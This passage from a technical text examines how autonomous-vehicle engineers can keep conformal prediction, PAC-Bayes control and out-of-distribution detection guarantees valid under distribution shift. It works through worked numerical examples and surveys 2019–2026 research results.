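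She might instead assume that no situation becomes more than ten times as frequent, where a situation includes what the other drivers do. Failures are then at most ten times as frequent too, so the bound is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times lower than before. But the assumption rules out new situations, because ten times zero is zero, and it rules out large increases in rare ones. In the earlier example, snow became 10,000 times as frequent, and allowing for that increase would raise the bound back to 10⁻².

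The engineer can also combine the two assumptions. If a share η of the new encounters may be of any kind and the rest obey the tenfold limit, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + η. The η term makes up nearly all of this bound unless the engineer can show that new situations account for only a few encounters in 100,000.

### Known changes in the inputs

Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, and sometimes the engineer knows by how much. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe a method for this case, weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. It gives every encounter, including the new one, the weight w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x) and divides each weight by the total:

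p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x_new))

The radius q is the smallest calibration score at which the shares p_i of encounters with scores up to q add up to at least 1 − α. If outcomes depend on inputs as before and the weights are exact, the disc contains the new vehicle with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof adapts the ranking argument. Suppose someone sees all n + 1 encounters but does not know which is the new one. If the encounters are exchangeable, each is the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). Under the known shift, encounter i is the new one with probability p_i, so the proof weights each encounter by p_i instead of 1/(n + 1).

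In the earlier example, rainy encounters have a weight of 4 and dry ones a weight of 2/3. Suppose 100 of the 999 calibration encounters are rainy, α is 0.01, and the new encounter takes place in rain. The weights add up to about 1,003, and 1% of that is 10.03. The new encounter takes up 4 of this, because its score is unknown and the method treats it as infinite. The calibration encounters above the radius can therefore have a total weight of at most 6.03, which is enough for one rainy encounter and three dry ones. Without weights, nine encounters could lie above the radius, whatever the weather. Since rain causes many of the largest errors, the weighted disc is larger.

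The disc becomes infinite if the new encounter has more than 1% of the total weight. With 999 calibration encounters whose weights average about 1, this happens for any input that is more than about ten times as common in operation as in the log. An infinite disc is a useful warning, but the engineer gets it only if she knows the weight.

She usually has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs, often by training a classifier to tell logged inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input probability c of being new, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c). The coverage guarantee then holds for the distribution that the estimated weights describe, which may differ from the real one.

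Suppose she estimates that it rains in 30% of encounters when the true figure is 40%. The total variation distance between the estimated and real distributions is 0.1, so a guarantee of 99% falls to 89%. Comparing frequencies gives a much better bound. Rain is 4/3 as common as she thinks and dry roads are less common, so the miss rate is at most 4/3 of 1%, or 1.33%. This bound requires that she has not badly underestimated how common any kind of input is, which is hardest to check for the rarest kinds.

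With enough new inputs, she can test her estimate of how the inputs have changed. To test whether drivers still behave the same way in the rain, she also needs outcomes from the new conditions.

### Slow drift and sudden change

Often nobody knows how traffic is changing, only that recent encounters resemble the next one more closely than old ones do. For this case, Barber and colleagues fix the weights in advance. Each calibration encounter gets a weight between 0 and 1, the new encounter gets a weight of 1, and the radius follows from the weighted shares as before. If the encounters are independent,

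coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n)

where d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of encounter i and that of the new encounter. (A more general version does not need independence.)

To see why, we pick one of the n + 1 encounters at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Whatever the distributions are, its score is at most the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α. We then swap the chosen encounter with the new one. If both have the same distribution, the swap makes no difference, so the new encounter has the same coverage. If they differ, swapping with encounter i changes the probability of any event by at most 2d_i, and averaging over the choice of i gives the formula.

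Suppose the distribution drifts by at most ε per encounter, so that an encounter k places back is at a distance of at most εk. If its weight is ρᵏ, with ρ a little below 1, then

loss of coverage ≤ 2ε / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.999, an encounter a thousand places back has a weight of 0.37. If ε is one in a million, the loss is at most 0.002, so a disc with a 99% target has at least 98.8% coverage.

A smaller ρ discounts old data faster and lowers this loss, but it leaves less data to set the radius. The radius is finite only if 1 − ρ is less than α, so the bound on the loss is always above 2ε/α. For that bound to be below α, ε has to be less than α²/2. With α = 0.01, the drift per encounter has to be less than 5 × 10⁻⁵. With α = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the distribution could move by only 0.0005 in a billion encounters.

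If a sudden change happened k encounters ago, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.999, this bound takes about 6,200 encounters to fall to 0.002. On the first morning after Sweden switched to driving on the right, k was 0, so the bound was 1 and no coverage was guaranteed.

Barber and colleagues tested the method with ρ = 0.99 and a target of 90%. In simulations of 2,000 data points, they compared stable data with data that changed suddenly or gradually. They also predicted how much electricity passed between two Australian states, using 3,444 morning readings taken over two and a half years. As a control, they shuffled the electricity data to make them exchangeable.

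| Data | Ordinary conformal prediction | Weighted calibration | Weighted calibration and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, stable | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulation, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

The results on shuffled data show that the change over time caused the ordinary method's shortfall. When training also gave more weight to recent data, the intervals on the changing data were narrower than the ordinary method's. All these figures are averages over time, and in the simulation with sudden changes the ordinary method's coverage dropped steeply after each change. The loss of coverage also matters less at a 90% target than at a stricter one. Barber and colleagues warn that the loss adds to α, so it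 can multiply the error rate when α is very small.

The formula can give a small loss of coverage even when the data are plainly not exchangeable. In one example, the chance of a 1 alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. A long record reveals the alternation almost with certainty, but if each chance differs from one half by ε, ordinary conformal prediction loses at most 4ε of coverage. A sharper version of the bound compares only the scores, so changes that don't affect the forecasting errors don't increase it. If the encounters are exchangeable, the fixed weights do not reduce coverage.

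The distances d_i still depend on the next encounter, which is not in the log. Barber and colleagues think that rough knowledge of the drift is often enough to choose sensible weights, but they leave open whether anyone can tell from the data that coverage will hold.

Engineers may also keep training a fleet's model after it is deployed. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds as the model changes. The method uses each new encounter first for calibration and then for training. To decide whether a position belongs in the next prediction region, it compares the position's error with the error on each past encounter, computing both with the model as it was just before training on that encounter. It excludes the position if the position's error is larger in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n comparisons. If the encounters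 are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − 2α, whatever the training procedure. The operator needs no separate calibration data, but a 99% target guarantees only 98% coverage. The main theorem assumes that the traffic does not change, though an extension covers mild drift.

### Every distribution within a given distance

Robust conformal prediction protects against every distribution within a distance r of the calibration distribution, so the engineer does not have to predict the direction of the change. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, review formulas for several distances. For total variation, the radius is the k-th smallest calibration score, where

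k = (n + 1)(1 − α + r), rounded up

With 999 calibration encounters, α = 0.01 and r = 0.005, this is the 995th score instead of the 990th. At r = 0.009 it is the largest score, and for any larger r the disc is infinite. More data allow a larger r, but r must always be smaller than α. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the engineer again has to justify assuming a distance of less than one in a million.

Total variation does not measure how far values move. For the two speed sensors, one reporting only odd numbers and the other only even numbers, it equals 1, its maximum, even though their readings may differ by just 1 km/h. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance treats small and large movements separately. It allows every score to change by up to ε metres and a share ρ of the scores to change by any amount. The radius is then roughly the calibration score at level 1 − α + ρ, plus ε. If a new sensor adds at most 0.3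 metres to any forecasting error and nothing else changes, the engineer adds 0.3 metres to the radius.

Distributionally robust bounds apply the same idea to an average loss. Many of them use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a loss changes by at most L for each unit of movement in its input, a Wasserstein distance of ρ can raise the average loss by at most Lρ. A loss that counts collisions has no finite L, because moving a car by a millimetre can turn a near miss into a crash. The condition is also hard to check for neural networks. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* that computing L for a common type of network is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases.

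Their own bound works for any model and any loss with a known maximum. It uses the Hellinger distance H, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the system fails with probability p under the old distribution, the bound on the new failure probability is

p + 2√(s(1 − s)p(1 − p)) + s(1 − 2p), with s = 1 − (1 − H²)²

s is also the largest share of situations that can be entirely new when the distance is H. For p = 10⁻⁶ and H = 0.01, s is 0.0002 and the bound is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 230 times the original rate. Most of the increase comes from the two encounters in 10,000 that may be new. Weber and colleagues applied the method to large image classifiers, for which the Wasserstein bounds would have been impractical.

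The engineer still needs a value for the distance. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, consider total variation impractical to estimate from samples alone. They derive other bounds, one of which needs only unlabelled data from the new conditions. It works for classifiers, which compute a score for every possible label. The true label of a new image may be unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest of these scores. The engineer can therefore partly check the assumption, but the bound can be loose. The paper's main results also bound the loss of coverage averaged over all α from 0 to 1, which is of little help to someone who needs α = 0.01.

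### A controller that allows for shifted disturbances

A designer can also account for the possible shift when choosing a controller. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) does this with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average performance of a controller drawn at random. The designer sets a distribution over controllers before seeing any data (the prior), uses the data to choose another (the posterior), and then draws the controller from the posterior.

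Their controllers steer a linear system that random disturbances push off course. The operating distribution of these disturbances may lie anywhere within a Wasserstein distance of ρ from the training distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n recorded disturbance sequences,

average cost in operation ≤ average cost on the recorded sequences + ρL + √(2σ²(KL + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1))

The costs are averages over the posterior, as are L and σ². L measures how strongly the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, and σ² measures how much the cost varies between sequences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. More data shrinks the last term but not ρL. The designer can reduce ρL by choosing controllers that amplify disturbances less. Earlier PAC-Bayes work on control instead added the same constant for every controller.

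Herceg and Antunes tested this on a simulated object with a position and a velocity over ten time steps. They set ρ to 0.08, which is large for this system, since a typical disturbance sequence has a norm of about 0.09. When they shifted the mean of the disturbances, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low at every sample size, while the robust bound remained valid. The robust controller also had lower costs under the shift.

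However, they chose a shift within the certified distance, where the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with high probability. The example shows how badly the ordinary bound can fail, and that allowing for shift need not make the controller worse. It is not evidence that real disturbances would stay within 0.08. The bound also limits an average cost, which can be low even with an occasional crash.

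### Calibration data from a generative model

A large allowance for shift makes the forecast regions large. Rahaman and colleagues try to reduce the shift first, by generating calibration data that match current conditions. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, indicates how the other vehicles' behaviour has changed. A diffusion model learns how forecasting errors depend on this quantity. On the road, the planner measures the quantity, uses the model to generate matching errors and calculates the regions from them, with an extra allowance because the generated errors may be inaccurate.

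The method was tested in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents. A car drives along a two-lane corridor while two other vehicles approach, one in each lane, and it has to change lanes to avoid them. In the original conditions, the other vehicles travel at 0.5 to 1.0 units per second. In all ten shifted environments, they travel at 0.55 to 1.05, and their sideways destinations come from a window 0.03 units wide. This window moves by 0.03 units from each environment to the next, or 0.27 units in total, compared with 1 unit between the lane centres. The experiment measures the vehicles' average sideways speed. The diffusion model was trained on every second environment, and the other five were held out for testing.

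The target was to keep the other vehicles inside their regions with a probability of 90%. The comparison included four planners:

- the original conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues, calibrated in the original conditions
- a planner with generated errors but no extra allowance
- a planner with generated errors and an allowance estimated from test data
- a planner with generated errors and an allowance calculated from a theoretical bound

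When the car planned its path once and followed it to the end, the original planner often broke the safety constraint, and the planner with generated errors but no allowance broke it in some runs. Both planners with an allowance were almost perfectly safe and reached the 90% target in all ten environments. When the car replanned at every step, the planners without an allowance had fewer collisions, even where their coverage was poor. Replanning provided part of the safety, so the runs with a fixed path are better evidence of the allowance's effect.

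The method still depends on knowing how large the remaining error can be. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this requires prior knowledge, and they estimate the size of the error from data in the same or neighbouring environments. Four of the five unseen environments lay between two training environments, so the experiment mostly tested interpolation. The theoretical bound limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, a kind of average movement, but the allowance in the experiment requires a limit on the largest movement. A few errors could move a long way without violating the theoretical bound.

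Their safety theorem also requires the planner to find an admissible path at every step. Computing a path took up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated samples, compared with 42 milliseconds without them. A car that replans every eighth of a second, the simulator's time step, would need a faster method. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work the case where the other vehicles respond to the car.

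### Adjusting the radius after every miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the sequence of encounters. It changes the tolerated miss rate after each forecast:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the long-run target, α(t) is the rate used to set the radius at step t, and γ is a step size. The term err(t) is 1 if the vehicle ends up outside its disc and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α(t), which enlarges the next disc, and a success raises α(t) slightly.

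The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The value of α(t) cannot go far below 0 or above 1. At or below 0, the disc covers the whole plane, so no miss can occur and α(t) rises. At or above 1, the disc is empty, so a miss is certain and α(t) falls. A single step changes α(t) by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The average miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most

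(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With γ = 0.01, α(1) = α = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, this is 0.01, as large as the target, so the average miss rate is between 0 and 2%. However, the rate can be well below the target but only slightly above it. Because α(t) cannot fall below −γ, there can be at most 101 misses in the 10,000 steps, compared with a target of 100.

For a car, the timing of misses matters more than their average rate. Suppose a car makes ten forecasts a second and drives on a quiet motorway for 5,000 steps, a little over eight minutes, without a miss. By then α(t) has risen to 0.51, and the radius has shrunk to about the median calibration score. The car then reaches roadworks, where every error is larger than any in the calibration data. Each miss lowers α(t) by only 0.0099, so the car can miss 52 times in a row, over more than five seconds. The guarantee still holds, because it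 covers only the average. In practice the run of misses would last longer, because a car learns whether a three-second forecast was right only after three seconds.

After the 52nd miss, α(t) is negative. With 999 calibration scores, the disc is infinite for the next 58 steps, and the planner has no admissible path. With a stricter target of α = α(1) = 10⁻⁶, a single miss puts the whole road off limits for about a million steps, or 28 hours. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods for their planner because a guarantee on the average over time does not ensure safety at each moment.

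An oversized disc can still be useful if the car responds by slowing down. A slower car stops sooner, so its planner can work with shorter forecasts. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs 2.9 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second but only 0.7 seconds from 5. Even the disc based only on the physical limits of tyres has a radius of little more than 2 metres over the shorter time, compared with 37 metres over the longer time. At low speed, the planner may therefore have a usable path that does not depend on the calibration data.

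This works only where slowing or stopping is safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and stationary taxis in San Francisco delayed an ambulance. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. Adaptive conformal inference also enlarges the disc only after a miss, so the change may come too late if the first miss leads to a collision.

### Whether weaker assumptions are progress

A sceptic can object that all these methods replace exchangeability with another premise that past data cannot fully test. If yearly shifts in traffic have never exceeded a total variation distance of 0.003, and the engineer sets r to 0.005 for next year, she is assuming that future shifts will be about as large as past ones. This is Hume's uniformity principle again, applied to changes in traffic instead of the traffic itself. Adaptive conformal inference needs no such premise for its guarantee on the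 average miss rate, but anyone who relies on it for safety has to assume that the misses will not cluster at a dangerous moment, or that the car can always stop safely.

The new premises are still weaker than exchangeability. If encounters are exchangeable, no situation becomes more than ten times as frequent, but encounters can stay within that limit without being exchangeable. An explicit limit is also easier to refute. If an operator finds that roadworks have become twelve times as common as in the log, she knows that her certificate no longer applies. Knowledge from outside the log can also support a limit. For example, decades of weather records may justify a cap on the share of rain, although they can't be used to predict how drivers will behave at a new type of junction.

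For a target of 1%, this is real progress, because an engineer may have good reasons to believe that the shift is no larger than a few tenths of a percentage point. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the total variation approach is of little use. She would have to show that new situations of all kinds make up less than one encounter in a million. Even if she could recognise every new situation, by the rule of three she would need about three million encounters in the new conditions with no new situation among them. If the car got through those same encounters without a failure, they would establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ directly.

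## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over to a fallback

An engineer who cannot limit how often new situations occur might design the car to recognise them as they arise. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding at run time whether an input comes from outside the distribution the model was built for. When the detector raises an alarm, the car ignores the learned forecast and hands control to a fallback, such as a simple program that brakes to a stop. The car is then exposed to errors in both the detector and the fallback.

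### Four meanings of "unfamiliar"

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that OOD data has no generally agreed definition. Discussions of OOD data mix up at least four properties of an input, each of which can occur without the other three.

- The input is improbable. On a logged route, the car is a long way behind a lorry carrying a boat, which happens once in a million encounters. The forecast is right, and a wrong one would do no harm at that distance.
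- The input comes from another distribution. The car moves to a city with more roundabouts, where it waits at a red light behind a stationary bus. The old log contains thousands of such encounters, and the forecast is right.
- The model errs. On a logged route, a driver on the far side of a junction signals left and turns right, away from the car.
- An error would matter. On a logged route, the vehicle directly ahead brakes, as vehicles often do, and the forecast is right.

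A safety engineer cares most about inputs that combine the last two properties. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, which is less likely to collide with something if it misses an unfamiliar species of bird in the distance than if it misses a nearby tree.

Even the first property is hard to turn into a test. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. A detector that flags only the least probable sequences would accept it. Many detectors therefore use other scores, such as the classifier's confidence or how far the network's internal values are from those it produces on the training data.

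### What familiar data can calibrate

The engineer can limit false alarms with any score in the same way that she set the radius of the car's disc. If she sets the alarm threshold at the 990th smallest of the scores from 999 familiar inputs, a new familiar input that is exchangeable with them triggers an alarm with a probability of at most 1%.

The engineer cannot bound the miss rate with a similar calculation, because they have no unfamiliar inputs to rank. A detector that accepts 99% of familiar inputs may also accept every input from the next unfamiliar situation, which is a miss rate of 100%. The engineer could not tell this from the 999 calibration scores, which would be the same if the miss rate were zero.

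Perfect knowledge of both distributions would not always help. Since total variation distance limits how much the probability of an alarm can differ between them,

miss rate ≥ 1 − false-alarm rate − total variation distance

If the distance is 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, every detector that judges one input at a time misses at least 69% of inputs from the new distribution. Many of those inputs look just like familiar ones, so missing them may be harmless. But if drivers in the new city respond differently to the same situation, the forecasts can be wrong even when the inputs look familiar.

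### Why familiar data alone are not enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs after training only on familiar ones. In operation, an unknown share α of inputs is unfamiliar. The algorithm succeeds if its expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the amount of familiar training data grows. This must hold for every α and for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

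They derive a condition that must hold for each pair:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

There must be no trade-off between accepting familiar inputs and flagging unfamiliar ones. The training data are the same whether α is 1% or 99%, so the algorithm has to find a single rule that is nearly the best possible for both kinds of input.

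This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose dim images make up 20% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and every other kind of image occurs in only one group. Always accepting makes no errors on familiar inputs, and always raising an alarm makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting dim images causes errors on 20% of inputs and flagging them causes errors on 10%, so the left-hand side is 10%. If only a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting dim images is better, with errors on 4% of inputs rather than 18%. The right choice therefore depends on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, which cannot be determined from the familiar data.

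Nobody can exclude overlap in general, so Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm succeeds for all pairs of distributions unless its set of rules is trivial. Even for pairs that never share an input, they prove that learning is impossible if the rules have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, every input is flagged by at least one rule, and at least one rule accepts infinitely many inputs. Ordinary classification is learnable when this dimension is finite, so detection is harder. They prove similar results for AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

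For fully connected neural networks, and for pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that never share an input, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A one-megapixel colour camera can produce only finitely many images, but that number has over seven million digits. If there is only one familiar class, learnability also requires that the set of detection rules contain almost every possible rule. An algorithm that allows for every pair without overlap then has no grounds for accepting an image outside the log, and this rules out almost every new image because almost no image occurs twice.

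Learning is possible again if there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, the inputs are bounded, and a single rule is nearly optimal both on the familiar inputs and against every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany them. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. An engineer has to choose a detector for the kinds of novelty she expects, even though its purpose is to catch what she did not expect.

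### Detection with a known gap

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more favourable results by using a weaker definition of learnability. Non-uniform learnability requires the algorithm to eventually stop and return a good detector, but lets the number of samples depend on the unknown distribution, whereas uniform learnability requires one sample size that is large enough for every distribution considered.

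| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never share an input | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known size |
| They never share an input, and one of the two densities varies with at most a known abruptness | Yes | Yes, under the same extra condition |
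| They never share an input, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The negative result in the top row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm achieves an expected error below α(1 − α) for all such pairs. When α = 1%, this bound is 0.99%, compared with an error of 1% for a detector that never raises an alarm.

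If every unfamiliar input is known to be more than a distance τ from every familiar one, an algorithm can draw a ball of radius τ around each logged input, accept anything inside a ball and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, whatever the sample size. It also flags familiar inputs that are more than τ from every logged one, but this becomes rarer as the log grows.

How quickly it becomes rarer depends on the familiar distribution. If the familiar inputs fill a ball ten times as wide as the small ones, comparing volumes shows that covering it takes at least 100 small balls in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. A certifier therefore cannot use non-uniform learnability alone to set a data requirement in a standard, and the company could collect data for years without knowing how much more it needs. The certifier can still measure the false-alarm rate of the company's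 current detector, so the unknown sample size is mainly a risk to the project's budget.

The assumption about τ is a safety risk because engineers cannot confirm it using familiar data. In an image, a child at the edge of the road may change a few hundred pixels, while a passing cloud changes nearly all of them. A threshold loose enough to accept the cloud would also accept the child. Garov and Chaudhuri expect wider gaps between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the internal values of a suitably trained network, but the engineer would need to know that the network maps unfamiliar objects away from familiar ones. Convexity poses a similar problem because it implies that any blend of two familiar inputs is familiar, but the average of two street photographs does not show a real street.

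Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detectors do much worse on recent benchmarks when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones, which supports this explanation.

### Detector results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually report FPR95, which *DAVIS* (2026) defines as the percentage of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold correctly accepts 95% of familiar inputs. This is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

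The best detectors miss few images that are very different from the familiar ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a detector based on a multimodal language model, which had an average miss rate of 4.33%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector that compares images with text descriptions, and its results depended heavily on what the unfamiliar images showed. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a hard test with 655 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, includes a task whose familiar classes are almond products.

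| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Missed at 5% false alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | *Fi-ImageNet-1k* |
| ImageNet | NINCO, a curated set of other objects | 16.9% | *Fi-ImageNet-1k* |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 60.9% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet | Textures | 18.2% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs of objects | CIFAR-10, similar photographs of other objects | 60.1% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
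| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.01% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| Almond products | Rye flakes | 93.4% | *ICONIC-444* |
| Almond products | One class of glass shards | 31.6% | *ICONIC-444* |

The figures from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are for a strong image classifier combined with the best of 21 detectors, chosen separately for each dataset. An engineer has to choose a detector before knowing what the unfamiliar images will be, so she should expect worse results. The almond figures come from the detector with the best average in that comparison. When the threshold accepts 99% of familiar images instead of 95%, most detectors in *ICONIC-444* miss more than 30% of even the unfamiliar images meant to be easy to detect.

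These tests use single photographs, whereas a car has several sensors and records many frames. Sinha and colleagues caution that it is often unclear how results on such datasets carry over to a robot. A low miss rate on handwritten digits is therefore no evidence that a car would detect that a kind of roadworks is unfamiliar.

### Testing performance instead of inputs

A detector can also monitor how well the robot performs its task instead of how the inputs look. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a shift only if it raises the robot's expected cost, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the robot performs a task.

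They train the controller with a version of PAC-Bayes theory that applies to one controller drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives an upper bound on its expected cost under the training distribution. The robot then works in n new environments, drawn independently from a single distribution, and records its average cost there. The detector raises an alarm if

average cost in the new environments − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) > upper bound on the training cost

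The square root allows for bad luck in the n trials. If the expected cost has not risen, the probability of an alarm is at most δ + δ′. A mirror-image test uses a lower bound on the training cost to declare conditions no worse than in training, and the probability that it does so wrongly is similarly limited. If neither test succeeds, the detector answers "unknown". It can limit wrong declarations that conditions are no worse because it has outcomes from the new conditions, which the theorems of Fang and colleagues assume are unavailable. The limit doesn't cover "unknown" answers, so a detector can satisfy it by giving that answer most of the time.

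In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up mugs from 500 simulated examples, with an upper bound of 10% on its training failure rate. With the false-alarm rate limited to 5%, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts to grasp bowls in simulation and after three on the real arm. It also raised one when mug positions varied over a range of half a metre, but not for the narrower ranges tested on the real arm.

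Farid and colleagues used a drone avoiding obstacles to compare the task-driven detector with two common detectors, which use the outputs of the drone's neural network. In one simulated setting, the obstacles were arranged differently from those in training, but the drone's expected performance was almost the same. The two common detectors raised an alarm for 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, and the task-driven detector for 0.1%. In tests on the real drone, the researchers used a fan to create wind of up to about 5 metres per second. The drone's depth images do not show wind, so a detector that relies on them cannot recognise it. The task-driven detector raised an alarm at the highest wind speed. But in ten real flights through narrower gaps than in training, the evidence stayed below its alarm threshold.

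The experiments are convincing evidence that performance can be good on inputs that look unfamiliar and poor on inputs that look familiar. The method is much weaker as a warning system. With the grasping bound of 0.1 and δ′ = 0.04, it raises an alarm after ten trials only if at least six grasps fail. If the failure rate has risen to 30%, this happens in about 5% of sets of ten trials.

If a car's cost counted only crashes, the alarm would come after several crashes. A graded cost is more useful because near misses also count as evidence. The drone's cost, for example, rose as the drone came closer to an obstacle. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future. This would avoid waiting for failures, but the predictions would have to hold in the new conditions.

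### Boxes around past behaviour

A box monitor checks each input as it arrives. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes the basic version, which had appeared earlier in work such as *Outside the Box* (2019). The engineer runs the network on its training data and records the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one layer, and these ranges form the box. In operation, the monitor flags an input if any of these neurons takes a value outside its range. The box can also help with a formal proof about the network, since the proof only has to cover values inside the box and the monitor flags the rest.

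A single box may contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons and five recorded inputs. For three of the inputs, the first neuron's value is 0.1 or 0.2 and the second's is between 0.5 and 1.0. For the other two, the first neuron's value is 0.6 or 1.0 and the second's is 0.2 or 0.3. The box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. A new input with the values (0.8, 0.8) is inside this box, although no recorded input is close to it. Separate boxes around the group of three and the group of two cover only an eighth of the original area and leave out the new input.

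Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around inputs that the network classified wrongly. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in boxes of correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if it falls in both kinds of box, and otherwise rejects it. If the monitor marks many inputs as uncertain, either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate its correct decisions from its wrong ones.

Bensalem and colleagues propose two statistical guarantees for such a monitor. The first bounds the probability of an error within each box, based on the number of known cases inside it. If 300 independent inputs fall in a box and the network classifies all of them correctly, the rule of three gives an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. These inputs must not be the ones used to draw the box, because those were chosen for being classified correctly. The second guarantee bounds how often the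 monitor is wrong about whether a future input belongs in one of the confirmed boxes. They leave combining the two bounds into one guarantee for the whole component to future work.

Both bounds assume that future inputs follow the same operational profile as the recorded ones. Suppose snow makes the network's internal values land in a box of correct decisions, and none of the 300 checks took place in snow. The network may then be wrong every time it snows without the monitor raising an alarm, and the 1% bound does not apply. Such a guarantee can help separate reliable decisions from doubtful ones in familiar conditions, but it does not protect against the unfamiliar conditions that motivate OOD detection.

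### The detect-and-switch calculation

Suppose the car meets dangerous unfamiliar conditions once in 10⁴ hours, the detector misses 5% of them, and 10% of the misses lead to serious harm. The rate of harm from misses is

10⁻⁴ × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is 500 times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. With the 65% miss rate on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, it would be 6.5 × 10⁻⁶.

To reach 10⁻⁹ with the other numbers unchanged, the detector must miss no more than 0.01% of unfamiliar events. By the rule of three, supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 such events without a miss. At one event per 10⁴ hours, that many would take 3 × 10⁸ hours to occur naturally. Testing the whole system directly would take 3 × 10⁹ hours, so testing the detector instead is only ten times faster, and that gain comes entirely from assuming that nine misses in ten are harmless. Engineers can stage unfamiliar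 events much faster on a test track, but only the kinds they think of.

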